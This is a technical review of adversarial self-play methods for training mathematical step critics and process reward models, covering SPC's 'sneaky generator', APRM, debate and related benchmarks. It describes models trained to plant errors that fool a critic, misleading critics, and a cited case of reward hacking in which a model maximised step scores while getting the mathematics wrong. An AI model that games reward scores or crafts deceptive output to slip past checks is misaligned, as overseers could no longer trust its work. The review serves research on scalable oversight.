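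| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 solved, % | Error detection, MATH500 | Rechecking, GSM8K | Rechecking, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.4 | 64.4 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| On its own correct solutions | 50.8 | 67.4 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Full game | 51.7 | 71.4 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| Game with the helpful critic only | 51.1 | 68.9 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Game with the misleading critic only | 50.9 | 69.7 | −0.5 | −3.0 |

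The gain in problem solving is small, about a dozen problems out of 500, and simple training on correct solutions achieved more than half of it. Error detection improved more. On a MATH500 test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, the model's accuracy at judging whether a step was correct rose from 55.4%, not far above guessing, to 67.5%. GPT-4o selected the incorrect steps for this test, so some of the labels may be mistaken. The MATH500 score of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 55.4% to 57.6% in the first round, then fell to 56.1% in the second.

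The last two rows show why the prover needs both critics. Without checking the solution, the prover can learn to follow every critique if all of them are helpful, or to ignore every critique if all of them are misleading.

### Whether winning goes with being right

In the Critic-Discernment Game, a program checks the final answer, so no player can win by persuasion alone. In debate, models argue before a judge, usually a weaker model, which decides who wins. This allows training where no reference answer exists, but only if the winners tend to be right. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately when the debaters had trained to beat each other. It found no such relationship for models trained to persuade a judge without an opponent.

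In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, asked whether the critic itself has to improve. Its researchers used best-of-N selection to imitate training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, then 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged them. The researchers imitated training the solver by choosing the solution with the best verdict out of several, and training the critic by choosing the most damaging critique.

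On the programming questions, when there was no critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best raised their win rate but made them less likely to be correct. With a critic, accuracy rose as selection became stricter, so surviving criticism was a better sign of correctness than pleasing the judge. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no further difference on any of the three kinds of question.

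With so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, and it cannot show what would happen over many rounds of real training. Arcadia Alignment also forbade its critic to concede that a solution was correct, so selection favoured persuasive attacks on right and wrong solutions alike. The stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, because they contained a worked counterexample proving the program wrong. On another question, even the strongest critiques contained no counterexample, and selecting for them made the chosen solutions less accurate.

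## Sneaky steps against a step critic in mathematics

Kirchner's critic scores whole solutions and cannot identify the step where an error occurs. Chen and colleagues' Self-Play Critic (SPC), released in April 2025 and presented at NeurIPS later that year, applies the game to single steps. Its injector, the "sneaky generator", rewrites one step of a correct solution. Its critic reads the problem and the steps so far, then explains whether the latest step is right.

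### A start from human labels

Both players in Chen and colleagues' game began as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and first trained on examples built from PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of mathematical solutions. Their abstract describes the game as "eliminating the need for manual step-level annotation", but that holds only for the later rounds.

OpenAI researchers had collected these labels two years earlier for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). People marked each step of 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. Because the labels were expensive, the researchers favoured solutions that reached a wrong answer but were rated highly by their current process reward model. In a smaller experiment that used a large model in place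 of human labellers, they estimated that this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. The examples behind SPC's first models therefore already contained a disproportionate share of mistakes that a critic tends to miss.

PRM800K contains many pairs of steps, one correct and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution. To train the injector, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 both steps and asked it to write out how one could turn the correct step into the wrong one, without revealing that it had seen the wrong one. GPT-4 first had to choose one of five types of error:

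- a logical error, such as an incomplete list of factors
- a calculation error, such as a faulty simplification or substitution
- a misunderstanding of the conditions, such as using only part of what the problem states
- a wrong rule, formula or property
- a wrong approach

The injector then learned to follow the same routine through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs. The wrong step in each of the 13,000 examples was a real mistake by a model, so the first injector learned to imitate natural errors. Later rounds don't compare the injector's errors with real ones, although a penalty keeps it from moving far from its starting point.

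To produce the critic's examples, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, judged a mix of correct and wrong steps. Its critiques were long and often lacked a clear verdict, so GPT-4o rewrote them in a fixed format with a summary of the partial solution, a short critique and a conclusion. The team kept a critique only if its verdict matched the human label. That left 21,800 examples, 9,400 on correct steps and 12,400 on wrong ones.

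After this, SPC needs only problems with reference answers. But the team never ran the game without the supervised start, so we can't tell from its results whether the human labels were necessary. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) describe a later mathematics game that uses no such labels in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*. One model corrupts part of a correct solution and then tries to reach the right answer despite the corruption. It almost never recovered early in training, so they also trained it on repairs it had written itself after seeing the clean and corrupted versions side by side.

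### One altered step through the loop

Three solvers, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, wrote the correct solutions used in SPC's game. Each attempted the problems in PRM800K's training set four times. The team dropped the problems that a solver never solved and built about 90% of the data from those it solved once or twice. Each solver then wrote 16 new solutions to each of its medium-difficulty problems. A program picked one step for the injector to alter from every solution that reached the right answer.

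One problem is to convert the binary number 1011001 to base 4. Each base-4 digit corresponds to two binary digits, so the solution pairs the binary digits from the right and converts each pair to get 1121. The injector chose "calculation error" from its list and changed the result to 11121.

As in the pencil example, the confirmation check compares completions from both versions of the step. Here, the solver that produced the original solution writes them. The alteration counts as an error only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none from the altered step do. In the base-4 problem, nothing would lead a solver that uses 11121 as the converted number back to 1121, so the alteration passes the check.

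This rule excludes many real errors. If the solver repairs a mistake even once, the mistake doesn't count, so the game concentrates on errors from which that solver cannot recover. The 75% condition also means that the chosen step in a medium problem probably comes after the hardest part, since the solver succeeded at most half the time from the beginning. The rule doesn't prove that a step is wrong, because a valid but awkward step could also cause a weak solver to fail.

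The confirmed error then goes to the critic. In the base-4 problem, the critic wrote that the digits should combine to 1121 and concluded that the step was incorrect, so the critic earned +1 and the injector −1. The error was easy to catch because seven binary digits make only four groups, so a five-digit result cannot be right.

### From wins and losses to updates

Chen and colleagues train offline: the models first play a large number of games, and training then runs on the stored results. An output's advantage is

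advantage = reward − average reward of all samples − β × KL(current model, initial model)

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty with a weight β of 0.1, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the initial model. Because the stored outputs come from an older version of the model, training also multiplies each update by the ratio of the output's probability under the current model to its probability under that older version. A supervised term with a weight of 0.15 adds further stability.

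SPC compares each output's reward with the average over the whole data set, whereas GRPO compares it with the rewards of other attempts at the same task. The mix of data in SPC therefore determines the size of the advantages. Half of the critic's samples are right verdicts and half are wrong, so the average reward is zero and the advantages are +1 and −1 before the KL penalty.

The injector's training data contain equal numbers of three outcomes: an alteration that failed the confirmation check, a real error that the critic caught, and a real error that the critic missed. A missed error earns a reward of +1 and the other two outcomes earn −1, so the average reward is −1/3. Subtracting this average gives a missed error an advantage of +4/3 and each of the other outcomes −2/3. Missed errors are roughly 4% of the first injector's attempts, but the equal mix makes them a third of its training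 data.

With a single average for all the data, the critic can learn from differences between steps instead of between good and bad critiques if the right verdicts come mostly from easy steps and the wrong ones from hard steps. The team therefore had the critic judge each planted error four times and paired a right verdict with a wrong one on the same step. After the first round, the critic trained on these pairs scored 76.8% on ProcessBench, compared with 75.0% for one trained without them. Like GRPO's signal, such pairs exist only for errors that the critic catches in some attempts and misses in others.

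The mix of correct and wrong steps in the training data can greatly affect a critic's performance. *StepWiser* (2025) describes a model that reasons about each part of a solution before judging it. When its developers stopped balancing correct and wrong steps, the model learned to accept almost everything, so its ProcessBench score fell from 60.5 to 47.9.

SPC has a supervised start and two rounds of self-play, so there are three versions of each player, numbered 0 to 2. In the first round, injector 0 played critic 0 and produced 6,400 samples for the critic and 6,000 for the injector. Training on these gave injector 1 and critic 1. In the second round, injector 1 played critic 0 and produced another 6,800 samples for the critic and 6,000 for the injector. The team then retrained the supervised models, injector 0 and critic 0, on the merged data from both rounds to obtain injector 2 and critic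 2.

Critic 2 is therefore critic 0 trained on 13,200 samples from games that critic 0 played, rather than a further-trained critic 1. Only the injector improved between the two rounds of data, so the loop is much shorter than the self-play used to train Go programs.

### Accuracy on human-labelled steps

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve models and had experts mark the first error in each. They kept a solution only if three experts agreed. The standard task is to find the first error or report that there is none. Chen and colleagues reduced this to judging whether a single step is correct. They removed everything after that step and used equal numbers of correct and wrong steps.

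That task is much easier than the standard one, because random guessing gets half of the verdicts right. On the standard task, a critic that accepts each correct step 80% of the time would accept every step of a correct seven-step solution only 21% of the time, if its verdicts were independent. So the percentages below are not comparable with published ProcessBench F1 scores. The four columns before the average give results by problem source, from school level to olympiad level.

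| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained for the task | 64.2 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o, untrained for the task | 75.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 | 64.5 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, untrained for the task | 79.0 | 81.3 | 73.4 | 67.3 | 75.2 |
| Critic 0 (supervised start) | 78.0 | 74.1 | 67.8 | 63.2 | 70.8 |
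| Critic 1 | 82.0 | 80.3 | 74.8 | 70.3 | 76.8 |
| Critic 2 | 84.2 | 80.8 | 76.5 | 69.2 | 77.7 |

The supervised start raised the average by 8.0 points, the first round of self-play by 6.0 and the second by 0.9. With this many test steps, the random choice of steps moves each average by about 0.7 points, so the second round may have added nothing. The second round also doubled the training data, and the team did not test whether 6,800 more samples from injector 0 would have helped as much.

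The first round is more convincing. Critic 0 learned from critiques written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and scored 4.4 points below that model. Self-play then raised the critic's score above the model's, even though the critic writes much shorter critiques.

One of the paper's examples shows the change. The problem is to find all positive integers n and k₁, …, kₙ such that the k's add up to 5n − 4 and their reciprocals add up to 1. The solution tries n = 1, correctly finds k₁ = 1, and then wrongly states that this contradicts 1/k₁ = 1. Critic 0 accepts the step, arguing that the denominators must be distinct, a condition the problem doesn't mention. Critic 2 substitutes k₁ = 1, sees that the equation holds and reports a logical error. But its summary still approves of the solution's earlier idea of using sums of distinct fractions. The reward depends only on the verdict, so self-play doesn't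 directly penalize such remarks.

On the standard version of ProcessBench, researchers have since reached high scores without planted errors. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an F1 score of 85.2 for a 4B reasoning model trained on only 3,200 examples with outcome labels but no step labels. The paper attributes much of this score to reasoning habits the model already had. In the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), however, a process reward model with additional large-scale step supervision scored best, and a model trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly. A developer who starts from a strong reasoning model may need neither step labels nor an injector to do well on this benchmark, but an ordinary process reward model still seems to benefit from step labels.

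### Missed errors and false alarms

For two other tests, Chen and colleagues give separate figures for correct and wrong steps.

The PRM800K test has 1,341 pairs of steps. Both steps in a pair continue the same partial solution, so the critic can't tell them apart by the difficulty of the problem or by signs of trouble in earlier steps. But the solutions come from the same collection as the supervised training data. DeltaBench is a better test of transfer because SPC trained only on short solutions by ordinary models. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built DeltaBench from the output of reasoning models such as QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, which try an approach, question it and start again. A typical solution runs to more than 4,000 tokens.

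| Test | Critic | Correct steps accepted, % | Wrong steps reported, % | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Critic 0 | 67.8 | 74.2 | 71.0 |
| PRM800K | Critic 1 | 59.4 | 86.1 | 72.8 |
| PRM800K | Critic 2 | 74.8 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| DeltaBench | Critic 0 | 45.9 | 64.0 | 54.9 |
| DeltaBench | Critic 1 | 68.4 | 49.3 | 58.8 |
| DeltaBench | Critic 2 | 68.2 | 52.8 | 60.5 |

On PRM800K, the critic reported 86.1% of wrong steps after the first round, up from 74.2%, but its false alarms also rose, from 32.2% of correct steps to 40.6%. Most of this change came from reporting errors more often, and the average of its accuracy on wrong steps and on correct steps rose by only 1.8 points. After the second round, it reported 76.9% of wrong steps, and false alarms fell to 25.2%. The critic after two rounds is better than the original on both measures, though by only 2.7 points on wrong steps.

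After two rounds of self-play against hidden errors, the critic got worse at finding the real errors in DeltaBench's long reasoning. The share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. Its average score rose to 60.5%, which is not far above guessing, and only because it accepted 68.2% of the correct steps, up from 45.9%.

Whether this is still an improvement depends on how common errors are. In a 100-step solution with 10 wrong steps, critic 0 would catch about 6 of them and raise 49 false alarms at the DeltaBench rates. Critic 2 would catch about 5 and raise 29 false alarms. Someone who has to read every report would prefer critic 2, but someone for whom a missed error is unacceptable might not.

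Two process reward models in the same test were far less balanced. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which was trained on the same human labels as SPC, accepted 90.1% of the correct steps in DeltaBench but found 26.8% of the wrong ones. Math-Shepherd, which was trained on automatic labels, found 98.8% of the wrong steps but accepted 7.7% of the correct ones.

### Checking each step while a model solves a problem

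Chen and colleagues also had the critic check each step as a solver wrote it. The solver could rewrite a rejected step up to five times before moving on. This avoids finishing solutions that have already gone wrong at an early step, whereas ranking complete solutions with a process reward model requires finishing them all.

The next table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500 and then on AIME 2024, a set of 30 much harder competition problems. "Vote" means taking the most common answer among five solutions from the solver. The process reward model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K.

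| Help for the solver | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 / 4.3 | 78.0 / 14.4 | 87.7 / 53.8 |
| Vote | 55.6 / 3.3 | 82.0 / 16.7 | 92.2 / 70.0 |
| Process reward model and vote | 60.4 / 3.3 | 84.6 / 16.7 | 91.8 / 73.3 |
| SPC | 54.5 / 5.6 | 83.0 / 17.7 | 92.3 / 52.6 |
| SPC and vote | 62.8 / 6.7 | 85.2 / 23.3 | 94.0 / 73.3 |

SPC with voting is the best or joint best in every column, but its margins over the process reward model are small. On MATH500, the margin is 12 problems out of 500 for the Llama solver, 3 for Qwen2.5-32B and 11 for the distilled reasoning model. The most striking AIME result, 23.3% against 16.7%, is a difference of two problems.

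The last solver writes long reasoning of the kind that SPC handled poorly in DeltaBench. With this solver, the critic helped on MATH500 but not on AIME, where accuracy without voting fell from 53.8% to 52.6%. This may be because a long solution to a hard problem gives the critic more chances to reject a correct step or accept a wrong one.

The team did not run the search with critic 0, so the gains show that a step critic is useful but not how much self-play contributed. The table also does not compare the methods at equal computation. An SPC search may write a single step several times, and the critic writes a short analysis of each attempt, so five searches use more computation than five ordinary solutions.

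### The failed second round

For the second round, Chen and colleagues first ran the improved injector (injector 1) against the improved critic (critic 1) and mixed the new data with the first round's. The resulting critic scored 72.0% on ProcessBench, which was only 1.2 points above the supervised starting point and erased most of the first round's gain.

The injector had won just 13.2% of these games, where a win is a confirmed error that the critic misses. Against critic 0, the same injector won 32.5%. When the team used that pairing for the second round, the critic reached 77.7%. They suggest that the one-sided game left the critic with little to learn and caused overfitting. They compare this to chess, where people improve most against opponents of similar strength.

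This explanation fits what is known about learning from rewards. When a critic almost always wins, there are few errors on which its attempts disagree. The data must still contain equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts, so the wrong verdicts on planted errors must come from a small set of steps, which a model can memorise. *Let's Verify Step by Step* reports a similar disappointment. As the labels came in, Lightman and colleagues tried retraining the model that selected convincing wrong solutions, but the process became unstable for reasons they could not find, and the resulting reward models were no better.

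Yet the two versions of the second round differ in more than the win rate. In the successful version, critic 0 wrote all the verdicts and was then trained on them, whereas half the data in the failed version came from critic 1. Offline training works best when the stored outputs resemble what the model being trained would write, and mixing verdicts from two critics weakens that match. The source of the verdicts could therefore explain part of the drop.

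Mistakes in the confirmation check could explain another part. Suppose that 5% of the confirmed errors are harmless and that both critics rightly accept all of them. The game counts each one as a miss. These wrongly labeled steps would make up 15% of critic 0's misses but 38% of critic 1's, because critic 1 misses fewer real errors. Training on critic 1's misses would then often penalize correct verdicts, and the problem would grow as the critic improved further.

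To isolate the effect of balance, a researcher would have to keep the critic fixed and vary only the difficulty of the errors it trains on. SPC's experiment does show that a second round of training against the newest opponent can undo the gains from the first, and that using an older opponent is an easy alternative. The drawback is that critic 2 never practised on the errors that could still fool critic 1.

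### What the injector learned

Chen and colleagues also measured each injector against a Qwen2.5-7B solver and the first two critics. The final column is the product of the first two figures, the share of all attempts that were real errors and fooled critic 0.

| Injector | Alterations confirmed as errors, % | Win rate against critic 0, % | Win rate against critic 1, % | Confirmed and missed by critic 0, % |
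|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injector 0 | 21.5 | 20.6 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Injector 1 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 13.2 | 8.3 |
| Injector 2 | 33.6 | 30.3 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| Injector 1, trained without failed alterations | 12.1 | 19.6 | 8.7 | 2.4 |

In the first round, the injector became better both at making real errors and at hiding them from critic 0. In the second, a clearly larger share of its attempts produced real errors, but those errors were hardly any more deceptive. Its win rate fell from 32.5% to 30.3% against critic 0 and rose by only 1.6 points against critic 1. The two goals conflict because a larger mistake more reliably causes the solver to fail but is also easier for the critic to detect.

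Critic 1 trained only on errors from injector 0, yet it cut injector 1's win rate from 32.5% to 13.2%. Part of this drop comes from its tendency to report errors readily, which also led to many false alarms on PRM800K.

The bottom row of the table shows an injector trained without the alterations that failed the confirmation check. It learned only from real errors, with a reward for those that the critic missed and a penalty for those that it caught. Only 12.1% of its alterations were real errors, compared with 21.5% for the supervised injector. This is probably because very subtle errors are close to harmless changes, and the injector had no examples of failure to teach it the difference. More surprisingly, its real errors were no harder to detect than those of injector 0, with a win rate of 19.6% against critic 0. Without the penalty for harmless alterations, a round of training against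 the critic therefore made the injector worse at its task overall.

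## Adversarial training of process reward models

Chen and colleagues trained a critic that writes a short analysis before each verdict. A process reward model returns only the probability that a step is correct. Juneja and colleagues trained such a model against an injector in APRM (adversarially trained process reward models; November 2025, ICML 2026). As in SPC, the injector (their "generator") rewrites one step of a correct solution, and the critic judges that step after reading the problem and the earlier steps.

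### What each player maximises

The critic gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The injector gets +1 for a real error that the critic misses, 0 for one that it catches and −1 for a harmless alteration. A player's utility U is its average reward over the steps in the data, the injector's alterations and the critic's verdicts. Suppose that a share e of the alterations are real errors, that the critic misses a share m of those, and that it raises a false alarm on a share f of the harmless alterations. Then

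U_injector = e·m − (1 − e)

U_critic = e(1 − 2m) + (1 − e)(1 − 2f)

With e = 0.8, m = 0.25 and f = 0.1, the injector averages 0 and the critic 0.56.

These utilities allow a Nash equilibrium in which the critic has learned nothing. If the injector always makes real errors and the critic flags every step, the critic gets the maximum of 1 and the injector gets 0, the most it can get against such a critic. Neither can gain by changing strategy. In training, half of the critic's examples are unaltered steps, and it loses a point whenever it flags one. The formal game leaves these steps out, so strictly speaking, the paper's theorems apply to a different game from the one the models play.

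Both players also have a penalty and a bonus in their objective:

U′ = U − τ × KL(current model, initial model) + c × H(current model)

The KL term penalises moving away from the initial model, as in SPC. H is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many outputs and zero when it always produces the same one. Both weights, τ and c, are 0.01.

### Comparing the altered step with the original

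The confirmation check is a program that compares the altered step with the original, without running a solver or asking a language model for a verdict.

The program first checks that the new step is similar to the old one but not a copy. The new step must be between half and twice as long as the old one, and their sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) must have a similarity between 0.5 and 0.9. The edit distance, roughly the share of the text that differs, must be at most 0.35.

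The program then looks for the error. It tests whether the formulas in the two steps are equivalent and whether they give the same numbers. It also looks for illegal operations (such as division by zero), theorems whose conditions don't hold, inconsistent units, and variables whose role has changed. As printed, the rule seems to require a wrong step to fail all of these tests. An ordinary arithmetic slip would not fail them all, so the code presumably uses a weaker rule.

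This check takes little compute, and it can confirm that a step is wrong even when the step still leads to the right answer, an error that Chen's method of completing the solution would miss. But a step can differ from the original without being wrong. If the original is x² − 5x + 6 = 0, doubling both sides is valid, even though the two left-hand sides are not equivalent. The check also requires a worked solution to every problem, while Chen's game requires only the final answer. The paper doesn't report how often the program's result matches a person's judgment.

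### What the theorems assume

The paper proves that the regularised game has an equilibrium. It also states that the optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA) algorithm converges to a unique equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning that the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor per step over the long run.

| Assumption | Needed for | Does it hold for the trained models? |
|---|---|---|
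| Each player has a finite set of possible outputs | Existence | Yes: steps have a maximum length and there are two verdicts |
| A player can choose any probability distribution over its outputs | Both | No: a network can produce only the distributions that some setting of its weights gives |
| Utilities change continuously with the strategies | Existence | Yes |
| Each utility is strongly concave in the player's own strategy, so there is a single best reply | Both, though existence needs only ordinary concavity | Yes for distributions, no for network weights |
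| The joint gradient is strongly monotone, so the two players' updates together pull towards one point | Convergence | The paper does not establish it |
| The joint gradient never changes faster than L times the change in strategies | Convergence | Not in general: the gradient of the entropy grows without limit as a probability approaches zero |
| The learning rate is small enough relative to L | Convergence | Unknown |
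| Both players use exact gradients and update together | Convergence | No: they use estimates from small batches and take turns |

The existence result holds for a game over distributions because the penalty and bonus make the game concave. Rosen proved that every concave game has an equilibrium, as *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) recounts.

The convergence result has a gap. Juneja and colleagues argue that if each utility is strongly concave in the player's own strategy, the joint gradient is strongly monotone. According to *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games* (2020), this kind of inference is valid in zero-sum games but not in general, and APRM is not zero-sum. For example, suppose two players each pick a number and lose the square of its distance from twice the other's number. Each has a single best reply, and the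 only equilibrium is for both to pick zero. But if both start at 1, each moves towards 2, then towards 4, and the numbers keep growing without limit.

A strong enough penalty would rule this out by outweighing the players' influence on each other. In APRM, the penalty weights are 0.01 and the rewards are as large as 1. The APRM paper cites *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) for support, but that work analyses a constant-sum game, in which the two payoffs always add up to the same total, and an algorithm that stores a separate probability for every output. A KL penalty does give that game a unique equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, but APRM's game is not constant-sum and its algorithm does not store a separate probability for every output.

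The theorems therefore explain why Juneja and colleagues chose their stabilising devices, but only experiments can show that the devices work.

### The stabilising devices

The KL penalty is meant to stop the injector from drifting into strange text. The entropy bonus is meant to stop the injector from settling on a single favourite error. The paper also offers a proof that the injector cannot collapse. With the KL penalty alone, the best strategy gives an output a the probability

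π*(a) = π₀(a) × e^(V(a)/τ) ÷ Z

where π₀ is the initial model, V(a) is the output's average reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. No probability is ever exactly zero. But at τ = 0.01, an output that earns one point more than another gains a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, in relative probability. With the entropy bonus the factor is still about 5 × 10²¹. An injector could satisfy the theorem and still produce the same error practically every time.

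OGDA is meant to damp the circling that occurs when each player keeps answering the other's last move. It updates the weights z of the two models by

z_next = z_now − η × (2F(z_now) − F(z_previous))

where F is the joint gradient and η the learning rate. If one component of the gradient has fallen from 1.0 to 0.6, an ordinary update uses 0.6. The optimistic update uses 0.2, as though the fall will continue.

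The models also take turns training, each for five gradient steps while the other stays frozen, so that each has a fixed target during its turn. PPO limits the size of each update. The critic trains on errors planted by both current and past injectors so that it doesn't forget how to catch older kinds of error.

### Benchmark results

The generator and the critic both started from Llama-3.1-8B and trained on the worked solutions in the training set of MATH, a collection of competition-style problems. Training took 72 GPU hours. To test the critic, Juneja and colleagues had it guide larger solvers, which could attempt each step up to five times.

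The APRM paper re-implemented the competing process reward models on the same base model. The strongest was ReST-MCTS, which took 60 GPU hours to train. It labels steps by searching many possible continuations and checking which reach the right answer. The next table shows the percentage of problems solved with ReST-MCTS and then with APRM. JEEBench consists of questions from India's engineering entrance examination. The last column is the unweighted average over the three benchmarks in the table and two more sets of competition problems, AIME25 and AMC.

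| Solver | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.6 / 91.4 | 69.1 / 70.3 | 84.3 / 89.4 | 80.7 / 83.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.0 / 91.0 | 68.3 / 73.0 | 84.7 / 90.4 | 80.3 / 83.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 93.2 / 91.4 | 70.3 / 74.4 | 84.3 / 90.7 | 79.9 / 81.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.4 / 80.0 | 50.7 / 53.1 | 40.3 / 44.0 | 51.0 / 52.9 |

On MATH500, which comes from the same source as the training data, APRM never beat ReST-MCTS. Its advantage is on problems from other sources, with average gains of 3.1 points on JEEBench and 5.2 on OlympiadBench. One would hope for this pattern from an injector that keeps finding new errors.

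The overall gain is 2.3 points, although the abstract reports 3.4. Several of the paper's averages don't match the scores in their rows, and one of these errors affects an argument. The paper lists ReST-MCTS at 72.6 with Gemma-3-27B and infers that critics trained on fixed data lose their value as solvers get stronger. The scores in that row average 79.9. With this correction, ReST-MCTS's lead over Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method, grows from 1.3 points with the 12B solver to 2.2 with the 27B one.

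On SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, APRM beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points, although Tree of Thoughts did better than both when the solver was Gemma-3-12B. The Gemma-3-12B results are oddly regular. APRM scores 3% to 4% higher than ReST-MCTS in all ten subjects, but chance alone should make the differences vary much more across small sets of problems, so this part of the evidence needs replication.

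The largest gains came when APRM's scores served as a training reward. Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B with GRPO on MATH. With a reward only for the right final answer, it solved 80.0% of MATH500 and 48.2% of JEEBench. Adding scores from ReST-MCTS raised these figures to 83.0% and 51.6%, while adding APRM's scores instead raised them to 86.8% and 58.6%. The step scores were summed, so a solver could increase its reward by writing more steps, which makes the reward for the final answer an important safeguard. In *Reward Under Attack*, a model trained to maximize step scores earned nearly perfect ones but got the mathematics right less than 4% of the time.

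APRM also had the highest precision and recall of the compared critics on a subset of PRM800K's human labels. The paper has no ProcessBench results, so APRM cannot be compared directly with SPC.

### How much the game itself contributes

The ablations cover two of the stabilising devices. These are results with GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, with ReST-MCTS added for comparison.

| Critic | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
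|---|---|---|---|
| Full APRM | 91.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 |
| No entropy bonus | 86.4 | 69.4 | 85.5 |
| No OGDA | 84.6 | 67.9 | 83.7 |
| Neither | 83.6 | 67.2 | 82.8 |
| ReST-MCTS | 91.0 | 68.3 | 84.7 |

Without OGDA, APRM does worse than ReST-MCTS on all three benchmarks, so adversarial training isn't automatically better than training on fixed data. Removing both devices lowers scores by only about a point more than removing OGDA alone, which suggests that the two partly address the same problem.

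No ablation removes the KL penalty or the past injectors, and none freezes the injector. Freezing the injector would be the most important of these tests, because it would show how much of the gain comes from an improving opponent and how much from having altered steps with reliable labels.

Two baselines come close to this test. A critic trained on a set of hard wrong steps averaged 80.0% with GPT-OSS-120B and 76.2% with Gemma-3-27B, 3.3 and 5.6 points below APRM, but the paper gives little detail on how this critic's training data differ from APRM's. The other baseline adapts *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), in which an attacker searches for answers that one reward model rates highly but a second does not. These answers are then used as bad examples to train a new reward model. The adapted version averaged 76.1% and 59.9% with the same two solvers. It treats disagreement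 between models as a sign of error, whereas APRM checks the step itself. But the original method was for whole answers, and adapting it to single steps may have made it less effective.

A larger injector helped more than a larger critic. When Juneja and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-2-13B in both roles, the average rose by about 3.8 points. This is surprising because Llama-2-13B is older and weaker at mathematics.

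### How the errors changed

The paper traces the injector's work on one example problem. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. After an odd roll, all the odd numbers double, and after an even roll, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll is a 2.

After 500 training steps, the injector miscounted the odd faces as three. After 1,000, it misread the rule and doubled every number on the die. After 3,000, it made no calculation errors but used the wrong method. It worked out both new dice correctly and found the chance of a 2 on each, 1/3 and 1/6, then took the plain average, 1/4. The correct weighted average is 2/9, because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

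The progression resembles the one in OpenAI's game, where the injector moved from a wrong multiplication to a misread condition. But this is a single example, and its last version doesn't fit the confirmation check. That version is almost 80% longer than the correct step printed with it and shares little of its wording, so its edit distance must exceed 0.35. Either the injector started from a different step or this example never went through the check.

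The trained critic still missed one recurring kind of error, the use of a theorem whose conditions don't hold. It accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs don't alternate with every term. It also accepted a proof that used Jensen's inequality where the function isn't concave. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the 8B injector is too weak to produce such errors. The training problems may be another reason, since few school competition problems require these theorems.

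### A score without reasons

A critic that gives only a score makes the reward simple, because each verdict is right or wrong and no persuasive wording can affect it. The score also takes little compute to produce, and a user can set a stricter or looser threshold or use the score directly to train another model.

But a score doesn't show why the critic objected to a step. In one chemistry example, Juneja and colleagues report that APRM caught a solver's failure to convert centimetres to metres in a pressure formula. The critic only rejected the step, and Juneja and colleagues supplied the explanation. The printed formula does omit the conversion, but the pressures listed below it are correct (a column of 0.28 cm gives 26.9 pascals). The critic may have rejected the step because of the formula or for some other reason.

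The critic could also have learned to recognise the injector's style, as small critics could in OpenAI's game. Most of the correct steps in its training data come from the worked solutions in MATH, while the wrong ones come from a language model. The limit on edits makes the style harder to recognise, and the gains on other benchmarks suggest that the critic learned more than style. If it wrote critiques, one could at least check them for signs that it relies on style.

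*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when models chose the better of two answers, 20–30% of their correct choices came with flawed critiques. This rarely happened when models solved mathematics problems, where it is hard to reach the right answer by luck. A step critic works on mathematics, but it also has only two possible verdicts, so it could be right by luck too.

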